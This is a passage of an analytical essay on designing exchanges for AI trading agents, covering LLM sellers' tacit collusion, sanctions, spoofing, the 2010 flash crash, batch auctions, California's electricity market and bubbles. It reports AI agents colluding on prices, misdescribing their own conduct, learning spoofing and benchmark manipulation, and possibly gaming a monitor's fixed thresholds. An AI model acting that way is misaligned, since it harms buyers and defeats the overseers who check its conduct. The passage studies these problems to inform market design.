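Some of these high prices look more like inertia than coordination. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, if only one seller had cut its price to 2.05, its profit would have increased about thirteenfold. None did, and the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly price without settling, and these sellers almost never wrote about cooperation.

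The sellers also rarely punished one another. Calvano's programs kept prices up by retaliating against cuts, but after the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A more aggressive rival could probably have taken most of their customers. Still, Lee shows that buyers can pay collusive prices for a long time even when sellers defend those prices poorly.

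Agents' descriptions of their own behaviour are also unreliable. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price and half well above it, but the agents called both outcomes tacit collusion.

### Who learns from a public price

Public prices give sellers a reason to cut prices, because buyers can more easily find the cheapest seller, but they also discourage cuts because rivals can see who made them.

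In Lee's market, each of the four sellers earns 0.20 per period if all charge the monopoly price. A seller who cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, an extra 0.14. If the others see this and return to the competitive price, everyone earns 0.08 per period, which is 0.12 less than at the monopoly price. When rivals respond after one period, two periods of low prices are enough to make the cut unprofitable. If they took ten periods to notice, the seller would first gain 1.40, and it would take 12 periods of low prices to cancel that out.

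Hiding prices from rivals would therefore make cheating more attractive, but an exchange can't easily do this while showing prices to buyers, since a rival can pose as a buyer. A double auction also publishes prices to everyone, but it publishes the buyers' bids too and lets any seller accept one immediately. A seller then has to choose between a certain sale now and the possible future benefits of loyalty to the group.

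Some information seems to help sellers much more than buyers. Wellford describes experiments from 1963 in which sellers chose how much to produce. When two sellers each knew only their own profits, none of the sessions ended closest to the monopoly outcome. When each could also see how the other's choices affected profits, 31 per cent of sessions did. This is another reason for an exchange to keep traders' costs private.

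A rule that prevents collusion at the start may not end it later, as one experiment suggests, though it did not use double auctions. In *Tacit Collusion in Auctions and Conditions for its Facilitation and Prevention*, Li and Plott (2009) gave bidders symmetrical preferences that everyone knew about, then auctioned several items at once with rising bids. Tacit collusion developed quickly and survived several rule changes that should have weakened it. It ended only when the experimenters secretly changed the bidders' preferences to remove the symmetry.

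### Fines compared with a written ban

If the trading rules cannot prevent collusion, an exchange can add penalties. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a market with two firms and two goods. One firm could make the first good at a cost of 40 and the second at 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale.

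If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the good that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divided the market, with each making 60 units of its lower-cost good and none of the other, the price would rise to 70 and each firm would earn 1,800 per round, about 356 more.

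The study compared three conditions, each with 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of market division and applied a published scale of penalties, starting with a warning. Fines then took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and a firm that continued could be suspended for several rounds. Good behaviour reduced the penalties.

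| | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Grok colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The sanctions reduced collusion for all three models and all three pairs. The threat alone was not enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

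Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a simple condition. Collusion stops paying when

*p* × *S* ≥ the extra profit from collusion

where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its size. In the example above, the extra profit is 356 and the lowest fine is 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630. The chance of a fine would have to be at least 56 per cent. With the highest fine, 1,800, a 20 per cent chance would be enough.

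People do not always treat the size of a fine and the chance of getting caught as interchangeable. In a 1987 experiment that Wellford describes, students and prisoners were about equally likely to conspire in an auction when there was no penalty. When the experimenter introduced a random fine, the students paid most attention to its size and the prisoners to the low chance of getting caught. Language models might also respond more to one than the other, so an exchange should probably test its penalties on the models that will trade there.

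The sanctions differed from the ban in more than the fines. Firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with details of what the program was monitoring, where they stood and how to recover, while firms under the ban received the same fixed text every round. Some of the improvement may have come from this more specific and timely advice. A version with the notices but no fines would help to separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

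A more serious problem is that the study defines collusion by how much the firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, not by what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose market this study copies, found that firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If the two firms specialise in different goods this way, 85 units of each are on sale and the price is 57.50. Without collusion, the expected price is 63.33 and each firm would earn slightly more. The study's thresholds would classify the specialised outcome as severe collusion, even though it lowers the price. Total surplus would be about 16 per cent higher than without collusion, because buyers get more units and the cheaper producer of each good makes most of it.

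It is unclear how many of the runs without rules looked like this. The drop from 50 to 5.6 per cent is strong evidence that sanctions can stop firms dividing up a market, but it does not show that buyers paid less. Lower profits do not show this either, since they may partly reflect the fines. The program also checked for much the same patterns that the researchers later used to measure success, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have passed both tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds this way.

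### What an open market would need

The experiment had two firms that could not change their names, a program with access to everything they produced, and researchers with no stake in the result. A market open to anyone's agents would have none of these by default.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss how to design such markets to be partly separate from the human economy, instead of letting them develop unplanned. They propose auctions to share out resources fairly and infrastructure to hold agents accountable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise this research programme's requirements as rules that reward good behaviour, permanent identities that agents cannot forge, records that nobody can alter, and contracts that software can check and enforce.

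A fine or suspension does little to deter an agent that can return under a new name. A cryptographic key can prove that the same agent made two trades, but not that two agents have different owners, and one person who runs ten sellers can collude without persuading anyone else. An exchange could ask each agent for a deposit, which the agent would lose for breaking the rules. In the two-firm example, an agent that planned to collude for ten rounds and then disappear would gain about 3,560, so the deposit would have to be larger than that, and honest agents would have to put up the same amount.

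Collusion is hard to detect. An overseer that reads messages can miss a prearranged symbol, and it has nothing to read if sellers coordinate through their prices. An overseer that looks at prices may not be able to tell an agreement from a habit. All 220 Gemini sellers in Lee's study, for example, opened at exactly 3.00 without communicating. Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and there was none in this case.

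An exchange could avoid the question of intent by penalising any price that was too high. It would then have to know the competitive price, which depends on costs that only the sellers know and would have reason to exaggerate.

Somebody also has to check that the enforcer is honest, because an exchange that earns a fee on every trade may be reluctant to suspend its largest customers. The system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested partly addresses this by publishing its rules in advance and recording every warning and fine in a log that it can add to but not alter. Because the thresholds are fixed and the market data are public, an outsider can recalculate who should have been penalised and look for cases that the exchange ignored. An overseer that relied on a language model's judgement would be much harder to check. But sellers can also use the exact thresholds to work out how far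 they can go without getting caught.

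## Manipulation and speed in running exchanges

Unlike colluding sellers, who have to rely on one another, a single trader on a real exchange can do damage alone, by posting orders that mislead other traders or by reacting slightly sooner than they do. Exchanges can fix some of these weaknesses by changing their own rules. Others have required action by regulators, prosecutors and, in California, the state government, which bought the electricity itself.

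### Orders that nobody intends to honour

Traders in a continuous double auction can all see the order book, and they use it to judge which prices others will accept. A manipulator can exploit this by spoofing, which means posting large orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. Other traders mistake these orders for real supply or demand and change their own prices, and the manipulator then trades at a better price.

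Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated this with two kinds of trader. One kind learns from the book and picks the price with the highest expected profit, like the program that Gjerstad and Shachat compared with people. For a buyer who is considering a bid of *P*, it estimates the chance of a trade as

(*T* + *A*) / (*T* + *A* + *R*)

where *T* is the number of recent bids at *P* or less that led to a trade, *A* is the number of recent asks at *P* or less, and *R* is the number of recent bids at *P* or more that nobody accepted.

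Suppose a unit is worth 110 to the buyer. For a bid of 100, *T* + *A* is 8 and *R* is 2, so the estimated chance of a trade is 80 per cent and the expected profit is 8. A bid of 104 has an estimated chance of 95 per cent but an expected profit of only 5.70, so the buyer bids 100. A manipulator now posts eight false bids at 100. *R* rises to 10, which lowers the estimated chance for a bid of 100 to 44 per cent and its expected profit to 4.44. A bid of 104 still has an expected profit of 5.70, so the buyer bids 104. The false bids also make sellers more confident of getting 100, so both sides push the price up.

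The other kind of trader resembles Gode and Sunder's random traders. It makes its own estimate of the security's value, adds or subtracts a random profit margin, and learns nothing from the order book.

Wang and colleagues let 28 or 65 traders choose between these strategies until nobody could gain by switching. They then added a manipulator who kept a large false buy order in the order book, and compared thousands of pairs of runs that were identical apart from the false orders.

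| Average effect of the false orders | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Total surplus of traders who learn from the book | −184 | −238 |
| Total surplus of traders who ignore it | +19 | +40 |
| Largest possible surplus, for comparison | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The net loss is about 0.9 per cent of the possible surplus in the smaller market and 0.5 per cent in the larger one. In a separate test, a manipulator who bought one unit, pushed up the price with false orders and resold the unit earned only about 4 more than by buying and reselling without them. Trading more units would presumably have earned more, but the harm to others can evidently be far larger than the manipulator's gain.

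False orders never change the quotes of traders who ignore the book, and these traders even profit slightly from the mistakes of those who are fooled. But in most settings, markets where all the traders ignored the book had a lower surplus than markets of learners, and their prices were further from the security's underlying value. This was generally true even when the learners were under attack. The exceptions were among the larger markets, where traders' own information was very poor.

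A market therefore usually loses more when no traders learn from the order book than when some do and a manipulator sometimes fools them. Individual traders also have an incentive to learn from the book. When Wang and colleagues let them choose again with the manipulator present, fewer did so, but in most settings some still did, and the manipulator could still mislead them.

### Repairing the order book

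A double auction relies on binding quotes, but a trader who can cancel a quote before anyone can accept it is not bound by it. Banning cancellations would be a poor remedy, because traders need to replace bad quotes and honest traders cancel constantly. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that traders cancelled 95 per cent of limit orders on NASDAQ, half of them within about a second.

One proposed defense is to hide the best one or two price levels on each side of the order book. False orders must then sit further from the current price to be visible, and they mislead traders less there. The manipulator also can't easily see whether a real order still shields the false ones from being accepted. In two of the three settings tested, honest traders did better than with the full book visible. In the third, the underlying value changed so quickly that the delayed information misled traders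 who learn from the book, and hiding even one level did more harm than good. Manipulators could send small orders to discover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk generally outweighed the gains.

An exchange could hide part of its order book without new legislation, whereas punishing spoofers requires legal authority. The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010, but prosecutors must prove that a trader placed an order intending to cancel it, and most cancelled orders were placed in good faith.

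Learning programs make intent even harder to establish. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program that was told only to maximise profit and discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that another profit-seeking program learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a trading program among simulated retail investors who followed the herd learned to manipulate prices in a way nobody had programmed.

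The goal of these programs was profit, not deception, but the rules made deception profitable. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) therefore argues that monitors should examine which behaviour a market rewards as well as how its agents behave. An owner could also forbid an agent to spoof, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect, so making spoofing unprofitable is probably safer.

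### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014) quote its account in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

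The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Markets were already unusually volatile that day when a mutual fund group began using a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

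Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. When fast traders buy those contracts and quickly resell them, volume rises and the program sells more, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

| Time (pm) | What happened |
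|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini is down 5.1%; buy orders in the book are below 1% of their level that morning; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price stabilises and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the crash |

The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds to stop a cascade of falling prices. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter and change orders. A single episode can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes into the recovery, so the end of the sale does not explain why the price turned.

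The pause applied only to the futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling as buyers disappeared, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. Few quotes remained, and some were "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, which firms post as a formality and never expect to trade on.

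The matching rules failed here because they give a seller the best bid in the book, however bad it is. The sellers had also given up the protection of a minimum price, which had made random traders efficient. A fund that sells regardless of price has no minimum, and neither does an ordinary stop-loss order once triggered. If the orders had included a lowest acceptable price, nobody would have sold a valuable share for a cent, although some sellers would have had to wait.

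Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms often bought or sold the last few contracts available at the best price just before that price moved. This left slower traders, including the firms that would normally have absorbed the selling, with worse prices. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and manipulation that included placing false sell orders before the crash. Later researchers doubt that he caused it.

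Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more often, followed by an auction to restart trading. The Chicago exchange could pause the E-mini by itself because the contract traded there. Shares trade on many US exchanges at once, so a pause on one would send sellers to another. After the crash, the markets introduced temporary "circuit breakers" that paused trading in a share and its options after an extreme price move. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators proposed keeping them. CME Group asked for an end to stub quotes and for common standards on cancelling obviously mistaken trades, which would also need agreement across exchanges.

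### A race that nobody wins

A continuous market rewards speed even on a calm day. Suppose a market maker, a firm that makes money by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, offers to sell a share at 100.10. News then raises the share's value to 100.50. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and nine other firms send orders to accept it. The exchange processes one message at a time. If all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation is processed first only one time in ten, and otherwise the market maker loses 0.40.

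Each firm can improve its chances by buying faster equipment. If all ten do so, each has paid for the equipment but its chances are unchanged. Market makers recover their losses by quoting a wider spread, so other investors end up paying for the equipment.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) describes the race for speed as a symptom of flawed market design. Prices of closely related securities move together over periods long enough for a person to notice, but not over a few milliseconds. These brief gaps repeatedly give the fastest firm a chance to trade against an outdated quote. Competition changes how fast a firm has to be to win these opportunities but does not remove them.

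Later research, summarised in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), measured the cost by examining every message sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. Races accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume in the shares of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and cost about half a basis point, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. This is small for any one investor, but it was about a third of the effective spread, the cost of trading immediately.

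Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then clear them together at one price. In the example, the market maker's cancellation would take effect even if it arrived after the nine orders, as long as it arrived in the same interval. If the market maker missed the news altogether, the nine firms would have to outbid one another and the price would rise towards 100.50.

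Speed would still matter if news came just before the end of an interval, but a firm with an advantage of a tenth of a millisecond could use it only about one time in a thousand. In a 2013 letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues added that batching would attract more orders at each price and so make small flash crashes less likely. Batching may also improve efficiency, as call clearing does in laboratory markets.

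### What batching delays

The main objection to batching is that it produces no new prices between auctions. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes that batch auctions replace the problem of a speed race with that of slower price discovery. Aldridge reviews a theoretical model by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu in which auctions should be held as often as news arrives if the news is scheduled. If news is unpredictable, auctions should be held far more often than it arrives, so that traders can respond soon afterward.

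This objection is much stronger against slow batches than against fast ones. An order that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average. That would be a twentieth of a second in the proposed design, which would hardly matter to a pension fund.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provides the best evidence from a large market, but its auctions were much slower. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five, which improved the market overall, though some measures of pricing efficiency were mixed. In March 2020 it changed to continuous trading during the day and kept call auctions at the open and close. According to the research that Aldridge summarises, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more efficiently priced, while pricing for large companies became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders took more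 of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer in the book more than doubled after the change and that spreads fell. Citadel Securities is a large electronic market maker with an obvious interest in continuous trading. Some academic studies found instead that trading became more expensive as market makers lost more often to better-informed or faster traders. The exchange's newsletter, The Taiwan Monthly, reports that trading value rose by more than 80 per cent, but the change coincided with the start of the pandemic, when trading increased in many countries.

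The evidence from Taiwan therefore shows that five-second batches have real drawbacks, at least for less traded shares, but it doesn't show much about batches fifty times shorter. Europe's periodic auctions are no better a test. The European Securities and Markets Authority found that traders had tied 99.9 per cent of the orders in them to prices set elsewhere, mostly on continuous markets. Such auctions can protect their users from losing out to faster traders, but they would have no prices to copy if every exchange worked the same way.

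An exchange can introduce batches or delays without a regulator's order. The US exchange IEX, for example, slows all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. But exchanges that earn money by selling fast connections have little reason to make speed worthless, so a change across all exchanges would probably require a regulator.

Batching also works only if the operator treats all the orders in a batch equally. Blockchains such as Ethereum already process transactions in batches, but Aldridge explains that the "block builder" who assembles each batch chooses which transactions to include and in what order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell to that buyer at a higher price. This brings back the front-running that batch auctions were supposed to prevent, with the advantage going to the operator instead of the fastest trader.

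### California's electricity auction

California's wholesale electricity market used a call auction, and it failed although traders did not compete on speed. From 1998 the state's Power Exchange collected bids and asks for each hour of the following day and set a uniform price where supply met demand. The exchange handled about 85 per cent of the electricity traded. A separate operator ran a second auction to balance supply and demand in real time.

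Between the summers of 1999 and 2000, wholesale spending on electricity in California rose from $2.04 billion to $8.98 billion. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) tried to explain the increase in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*. They estimated the running cost of each fossil-fuel power station from its fuel, maintenance and any pollution permits, then ranked them from cheapest to most expensive. They treated hydroelectric, geothermal, nuclear, wind and solar power separately. In a competitive market, the price in each hour should be close to the running cost of the most expensive station needed to meet demand.

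Higher production costs explained 21 per cent of the increase. Another 20 per cent was extra profit that owners of cheaper stations would have earned even in a competitive market, because the competitive price had risen. The remaining 59 per cent, about $4.1 billion, came from market power.

Sellers could have this power even though none looked large enough, because electricity is very expensive to store and most customers paid fixed retail prices, which gave them no reason to use less when the wholesale price rose. Of the five companies that had bought most of the old utilities' gas-fired stations, the largest owned about 9 per cent of the capacity in the market. Suppose demand in a hot hour is 40 gigawatts at any price and power stations can supply 42. If one company owns 4 of those, its rivals can supply only 38, so buyers need at least 2 from it whatever price it asks. If demand falls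 to 30, its rivals can supply everything and it no longer has this power.

Kimbrough and Smyth's laboratory buyers gained similar power when only one spare unit kept prices at the competitive level. In other experiments, buyers held down a single seller's price by refusing to pay it. California's utilities couldn't refuse, because they had to supply whatever their customers used. They bore most of the extra cost themselves, and one declared bankruptcy.

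The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* objects that a power station that earned only its running costs would never recover the cost of building it, so prices above running costs don't prove market power. This is a good argument against treating every high price as abuse. But Borenstein and colleagues found little or no market power outside the summer, which suggests that their method does not find it everywhere. Separate research by Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn, cited in *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* (2007), showed that the five large generators held back electricity they could have sold at a profit.

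Some traders also exploited the gaps between California's markets. Company memos that federal regulators released in 2002 described how the energy firm Enron collected payments for relieving congestion on the grid without relieving any. During the period Borenstein and colleagues studied, a firm that departed from a schedule it had filed in advance faced no penalty beyond having to buy or sell the difference in the real-time market.

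The auction's clearing rule worked as designed, but no rule required owners to offer the capacity they had, and the market lacked customers who would use less when electricity became scarce. The Power Exchange closed in January 2001, and a state agency took over most of the buying through negotiated contracts. That spring, federal regulators ordered generators to offer their available power in the real-time market and limited the prices they could charge. They also ordered refunds. An exchange could not have imposed these measures on companies that were free to sell elsewhere.

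Borenstein and colleagues also favoured making customers more responsive to the wholesale price. Research on the electricity market in England and Wales suggests that market power would be much weaker if even a quarter of peak demand responded to hourly prices as much as some industrial users' demand already did. This would restore some of buyers' ability to refuse, but regulators would have to allow retail prices to rise when electricity was scarce.

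## Harms that the market price leaves out

California's auction failed because some companies could hold back electricity that buyers needed. But a double auction can also give a bad result even when competition is strong and the exchange enforces all its rules. Traders may harm people outside the market, buy only because they expect to resell at a higher price, or lie about what they are selling. The rules for buying also have little effect on a trader that can take what it wants without paying.

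### When everybody else pays for the damage

If each trade has an external cost of 5, the second trade in the six-trader market (values 10, 8 and 5; costs 2, 4 and 7) does more harm than good. The buyer at 8 and the seller at 4 still have reason to trade, because they share a gain of 4 and other people bear the external cost.

Plott (1983), in *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, tested whether traders would hold back if they could see the damage their trades caused. Six buyers and six sellers, all students in California, traded several units each by calling out bids and asks. Every trade reduced the earnings of all 12 people, and each had a schedule showing how much they would lose. Competitive theory predicted 24 trades at $2.44 if the traders ignored the damage, but 13 trades would have been best for the group as a whole.

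In the last two periods of each session, the students made 24 trades in three of the four periods and 26 in the other, at average prices within about two cents of $2.44. Near that quantity, each additional trade cost every participant 4 cents. The buyer and seller each received a 5-cent commission, so even a pair with nothing else to gain made a cent each, while the other ten participants lost 40 cents in total. Plott concluded that knowing about the damage made no perceptible difference to how people traded.

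Plott also tested three remedies, each in two sessions. In this table, efficiency is the group's total earnings after damage, as a share of the most it could have earned. The figures are averages that exclude the first two periods of each session.

| Policy | Average price in the last period | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.43 in both sessions | −44.5% |
| Limit of 13 trades, first come, first served | $2.40 and $2.38 | 34.4% |
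| Tax of about 35 cents on each unit sold | $2.68 and $2.69 | 93.3% |
| 13 permits to sell, which traders could buy and sell | $2.65 and $2.69 | 98.3% |

The negative figure means that the group would have done better not to trade at all. Yet these markets would probably have scored close to 100 per cent on the usual measure of efficiency, which leaves out the damage.

The limit produced the right number of trades, but often between the wrong traders. Everyone rushed to trade before the 13 places ran out, and the experimenter broke the many ties with a table of random numbers. A keen buyer therefore had little advantage over one who barely wanted a unit, and prices never settled. The same thing can happen in the six-trader market. If the exchange allows only one trade, and each pair that could profit is equally likely to trade first, the average gain is 4, which is less than the damage of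 5.

The permits allowed the same number of trades, but a seller needed one for each unit sold. Sellers with low costs could pay more for permits, so they tended to get them. Plott calculated that efficiency could not have exceeded 46 per cent if the holders had been unable to resell their permits. The permits did slightly better than the tax, but the difference may not mean much, because many of the students in the permit sessions had traded in experiments before and those in the tax sessions had not.

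A tax of 5 per trade would also work in the six-trader market if the auction matched the right people. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 would still have a gain of 3 to share after tax, while the buyer at 8 and the seller at 4 could no longer trade profitably. But if the buyer at 10 met the seller at 4, and the buyer at 8 met the seller at 2, each pair would gain 6 before tax, and both trades would go ahead. The net benefit after damage would then be 2 instead of 3. The exchange therefore still has to give priority to the best quotes, even when the tax corrects what each trader pays.

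A better rule can fix this problem without changing the traders' motives. If every trade does the same amount of damage, the right tax equals that amount, and the rule-maker doesn't need to know the traders' values or costs. In Plott's market the damage per trade grew as people traded more, so the right tax depended on how many trades were worthwhile. The experimenter could calculate that number from the schedules. A real government would have to estimate it, and the bids and asks would contain no information about the damage.

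The tax also has to fall on what causes the harm. Plott argues in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that if a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, a tax should generally fall on the smoke and not on the factory's product. A factory taxed per unit of product would not lower its tax by installing a filter. Similarly, a tax on every sale of a chemical would charge a farmer as much as a poisoner, and would not stop a poisoner who was willing to pay it.

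A majority vote among the traders in Plott's experiment could have chosen the limit, the least efficient of the three remedies. Six of the 12 positions earned more under the limit than under the tax, and six earned less. Compared with the permits, the limit was better for six positions and worse for five.

### Buying in order to sell

Resale can correct a sale to the wrong buyer, but people also use it to speculate. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, let 8 to 12 people buy and resell an ordinary good whose supply changed at random each period. Average efficiency started at 65 to 85 per cent and rose with practice. People who had little or nothing to gain from ordinary trade did most of the reselling. When the possible gains were small, heavy trading sometimes left the group worse off than no trading.

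The random changes in supply may explain some of these losses, but Sherstyuk and colleagues also describe research with stable conditions in which double auctions were less efficient with resale than without it. In another such study, uniform-price auctions did better than double auctions when people could resell.

Resale matters even more for an asset such as a share, which people may buy only because they expect its price to rise. In one version of the experiment in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988), nine people traded a share for 15 periods. Each share paid an average dividend of 12 cents at the end of every period and a final $1.80 when the market closed. It was therefore worth 15 × $0.12 + $1.80 = $3.60 at the start, and its value fell by 12 cents each period. Every trader's screen showed the current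 value.

The traders all began with the same expected wealth, some with more cash and others with more shares, so nobody needed to trade, but they traded heavily anyway. Prices typically started below the share's value, rose far above it in the middle of the session and crashed near the end. This happened in 14 of the 22 experiments, though less often when the traders had experience.

The no-loss rule cannot prevent such a bubble. Paying $4 for a share worth $3 is not a loss if somebody else will soon pay $5, so the most a trader will pay depends on what they think others will pay. An owner setting a spending limit for an AI agent would also have to estimate what others will pay.

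Allocative efficiency does not reveal the problem either. A share pays the same dividends whoever holds it, so in the laboratory a bubble only moves money from those who buy at the top to those who sell. Outside the laboratory, a bubble can do wider damage, because a company with overpriced shares can raise money for a factory that nobody needs.

It takes very little intelligence to produce a bubble of this kind. Duffy and Ünver (2003), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, put nearly random programs into the same market. Each program quoted

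(1 − α) × a random price + α × the previous period's average price

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The programs could not spend more cash than they had or sell shares they did not own. They also became less likely to buy as the end approached.

Suppose the random price averages twice the share's true value, α is 0.8, and trades take place at the average quote. The average price in the first period is only $1.44, because the programs have no earlier price to copy. It reaches $3.38 in the third period, just above the true value, and peaks at $5.11 in the ninth, when the share is worth $2.64. Prices rise this far even though none of the programs tries to profit from the increase. After the peak, prices fall along with the share's value, and in the full model the growing shortage of buyers can push them down further.

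However, Duffy and Ünver built the overpricing into the model. They set the average random price above the share's true value to match the human results. If the two had been equal, trading would have drawn prices towards the true value. The simulations therefore show that a double auction with an ordinary check on funds lets a bubble form, but they don't explain why people overprice the share.

### Do language models form bubbles?

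In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested six models in a call auction for a share that was always worth 14. The share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period, the same as 14 in cash earned at 5 per cent interest, and it paid out 14 after 30 periods. They ran three markets for each model, with 20 copies of the model in each, and 19 markets with people.

The best models kept the price close to the true value of 14. The typical distance from that value, calculated from the study's squared errors, was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. It was about 4 for Grok-2 and 5 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 21 for the average human price. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, though small by human standards, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share too low. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models generally trade like the rational investors in textbooks.

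In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion. They tested 15 mostly newer models in a market with a true value of 60, and five of the models formed bubbles. Markets of six copies of o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B or OLMO-Think produced bubbles in every run, with average peak prices above 800. Qwen3-32B produced them in 40 per cent of runs. With three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, prices stayed at or very near 60. People had produced bubbles in five out of six markets with the same design.

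The two studies differ in more than their choice of models. Saxena and colleagues did not run a double auction. Their agents only forecast the next price, and a formula set the current price from the average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 allows for interest. Agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, and nothing if they were off by more than 7. If five agents keep forecasting 600, an agent that keeps forecasting the true value of 60 will see a price of about 489 and earn nothing, so the sensible response is to join the bubble. In Henning's market, an agent that thought the price was too high could sell its shares and keep the cash. This probably made bubbles less likely, although they still formed in the human markets.

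Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles in either study. One of Henning's three mixed markets had a noticeable bubble. Saxena and colleagues put one copy each of six models in a market together. Only two of the six formed bubbles by themselves, but the mixed market had a bubble in about half of 50 runs. Some of these bubbles came after a long calm period.

More capable agents did not always stabilize prices, and in this market an agent could earn more by making them less stable. When Gemini 3 Flash shared a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began by forecasting 60, soon found this unprofitable, and switched to predicting the others' forecasts. The bubbles formed and burst faster, and Gemini earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also gave up on 60, but more cautiously. It slowed the bubbles down and earned only 320.

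Some of the stronger models may have recognised the experiment. When asked about the instructions, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the study and its main result, though not the height of the bubble. Knowing about past bubbles did not make o3 avoid them.

Duffy and Ünver point out that a strict no-loss rule based on the asset's true value would have ruled bubbles out, because the exchange would refuse any price above that value. The experimenters could have enforced this rule only because they chose the dividends and so knew the value. Nobody knows what a real company will pay over the next 20 years, and an exchange that did know would have little need for a market to find the price.

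Milder rules require less knowledge but are less effective. Duffy and Ünver report that bubbles were least likely when the asset paid a single dividend at the end, or when people could not resell it and had another market to trade in, but could still occur in both cases. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, found that only experience shared by the whole group had brought prices into line with the asset's value. An open exchange cannot guarantee shared experience, because newcomers can join at any time.

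### What only the seller knows

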